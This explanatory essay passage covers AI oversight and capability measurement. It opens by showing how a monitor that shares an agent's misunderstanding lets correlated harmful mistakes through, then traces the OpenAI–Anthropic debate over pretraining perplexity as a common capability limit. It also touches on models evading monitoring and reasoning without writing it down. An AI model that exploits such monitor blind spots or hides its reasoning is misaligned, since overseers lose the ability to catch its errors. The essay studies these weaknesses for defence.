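Shared weaknesses are hard to detect from a monitor's average performance. Imagine a monitor that catches 90 per cent of harmful mistakes in tests, and an agent that makes 1,000 such mistakes. If the agent's errors are unrelated to the monitor's, 100 get past. But suppose 400 of the agent's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares. The monitor misses all of those and a tenth of the remaining 600, so 460 get past. A test using other models' mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

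Similarity between models lets findings transfer from one to another, but it also weakens the checks they perform on each other. A detector for false statements may carry over from one model to another because both represent truth in a similar way. If both also represent some false claim as true, the detector will miss it in both, and each model will miss it when grading the other. Researchers therefore have reason to study models that resemble the one they care about, but to check that model with something different, such as a model with different training, a program that tests the result directly, or a person.

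### One number for every model

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows what can go wrong when a theory treats all models as products of one process. It concerns *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The term dates from 1977, when Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues at IBM wanted a better guide to the difficulty of recognising speech than the size of the vocabulary, as DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026) recounts. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N tokens that actually appear in a text, then

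log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose that a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. These multiply to 1/64, so the log-perplexity is ln 64 / 3 = 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. When the text was not in the training data, log-perplexity is also a measure of the loss from *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of a language model's training.

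*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers. The paper makes its own claim of unification, that developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a network to compress data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a good predictor can give likely tokens short codes. The three tokens above would take one, two and three bits. If all the other techniques draw on one source, measuring that source should show how far AI has come.

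Pachocki published log-perplexity figures for OpenAI's models, measured on some of the company's code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These values are equivalent to choosing among about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

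Under the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has some advantages for this. Models have outgrown many benchmarks, but Lorica observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that pretraining loss has held up as a measure of progress. Loss also reflects gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss, as a METR employee noted in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

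Anthropic's chief science officer answered in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these examples, with scores on a capability index called AECI:

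| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress in that time, including its first reasoning models.

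In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would not cover. Ivanov fitted a linear formula to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About 52 per cent of the usual progress would therefore continue under a limit, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. On these figures, a limit could at most halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading closed models, and a limit would change the trend by shifting more effort into the later stages of training.

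Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. The argument from Goodhart's law supports this objection, because an imperfect score shapes a model's behaviour most directly in reinforcement learning. But draganover's evidence gives a reason for limits even if perplexity doesn't capture everything about capability. If a lower loss makes models better at reasoning without writing it down, a limit would help keep their reasoning where people can read it.

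Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers can change the number without changing what a model can do, for example by choosing different tokens. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16 as a single token, the word adds 2.77 to the sum. If the same word is split into two tokens with probabilities of ¼ each, it still adds 2.77, but the average per token is only 1.39. Ivanov corrected for this, but not every trick can be corrected for. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise. For now, the laboratories' figures are not comparable, because each company tests on its own code. oaoage notes that only the slopes of the curves can be compared across companies.

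Some critics suspected that the recent acceleration was partly an artefact of testing on code, which newer models train on more heavily. Ivanov's results are evidence against this, at least for open models, because the results were similar for web text, code and miscellaneous documents. OpenAI did acknowledge that its test set was small.

The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki's limits would use other measurements besides loss, and Kaplan wants to combine measurements of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much of that research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements are harder to reduce to one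 figure, and outsiders would need access to the laboratories to verify them.

They disagree mainly about how much a single number can predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI noticed the link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics after the fact, in models trained by its own methods. To set a safe limit in advance, developers would need to know what a model at 0.70 will be able to do after a kind of reinforcement learning that nobody has tried yet, and the loss curve doesn't show that.
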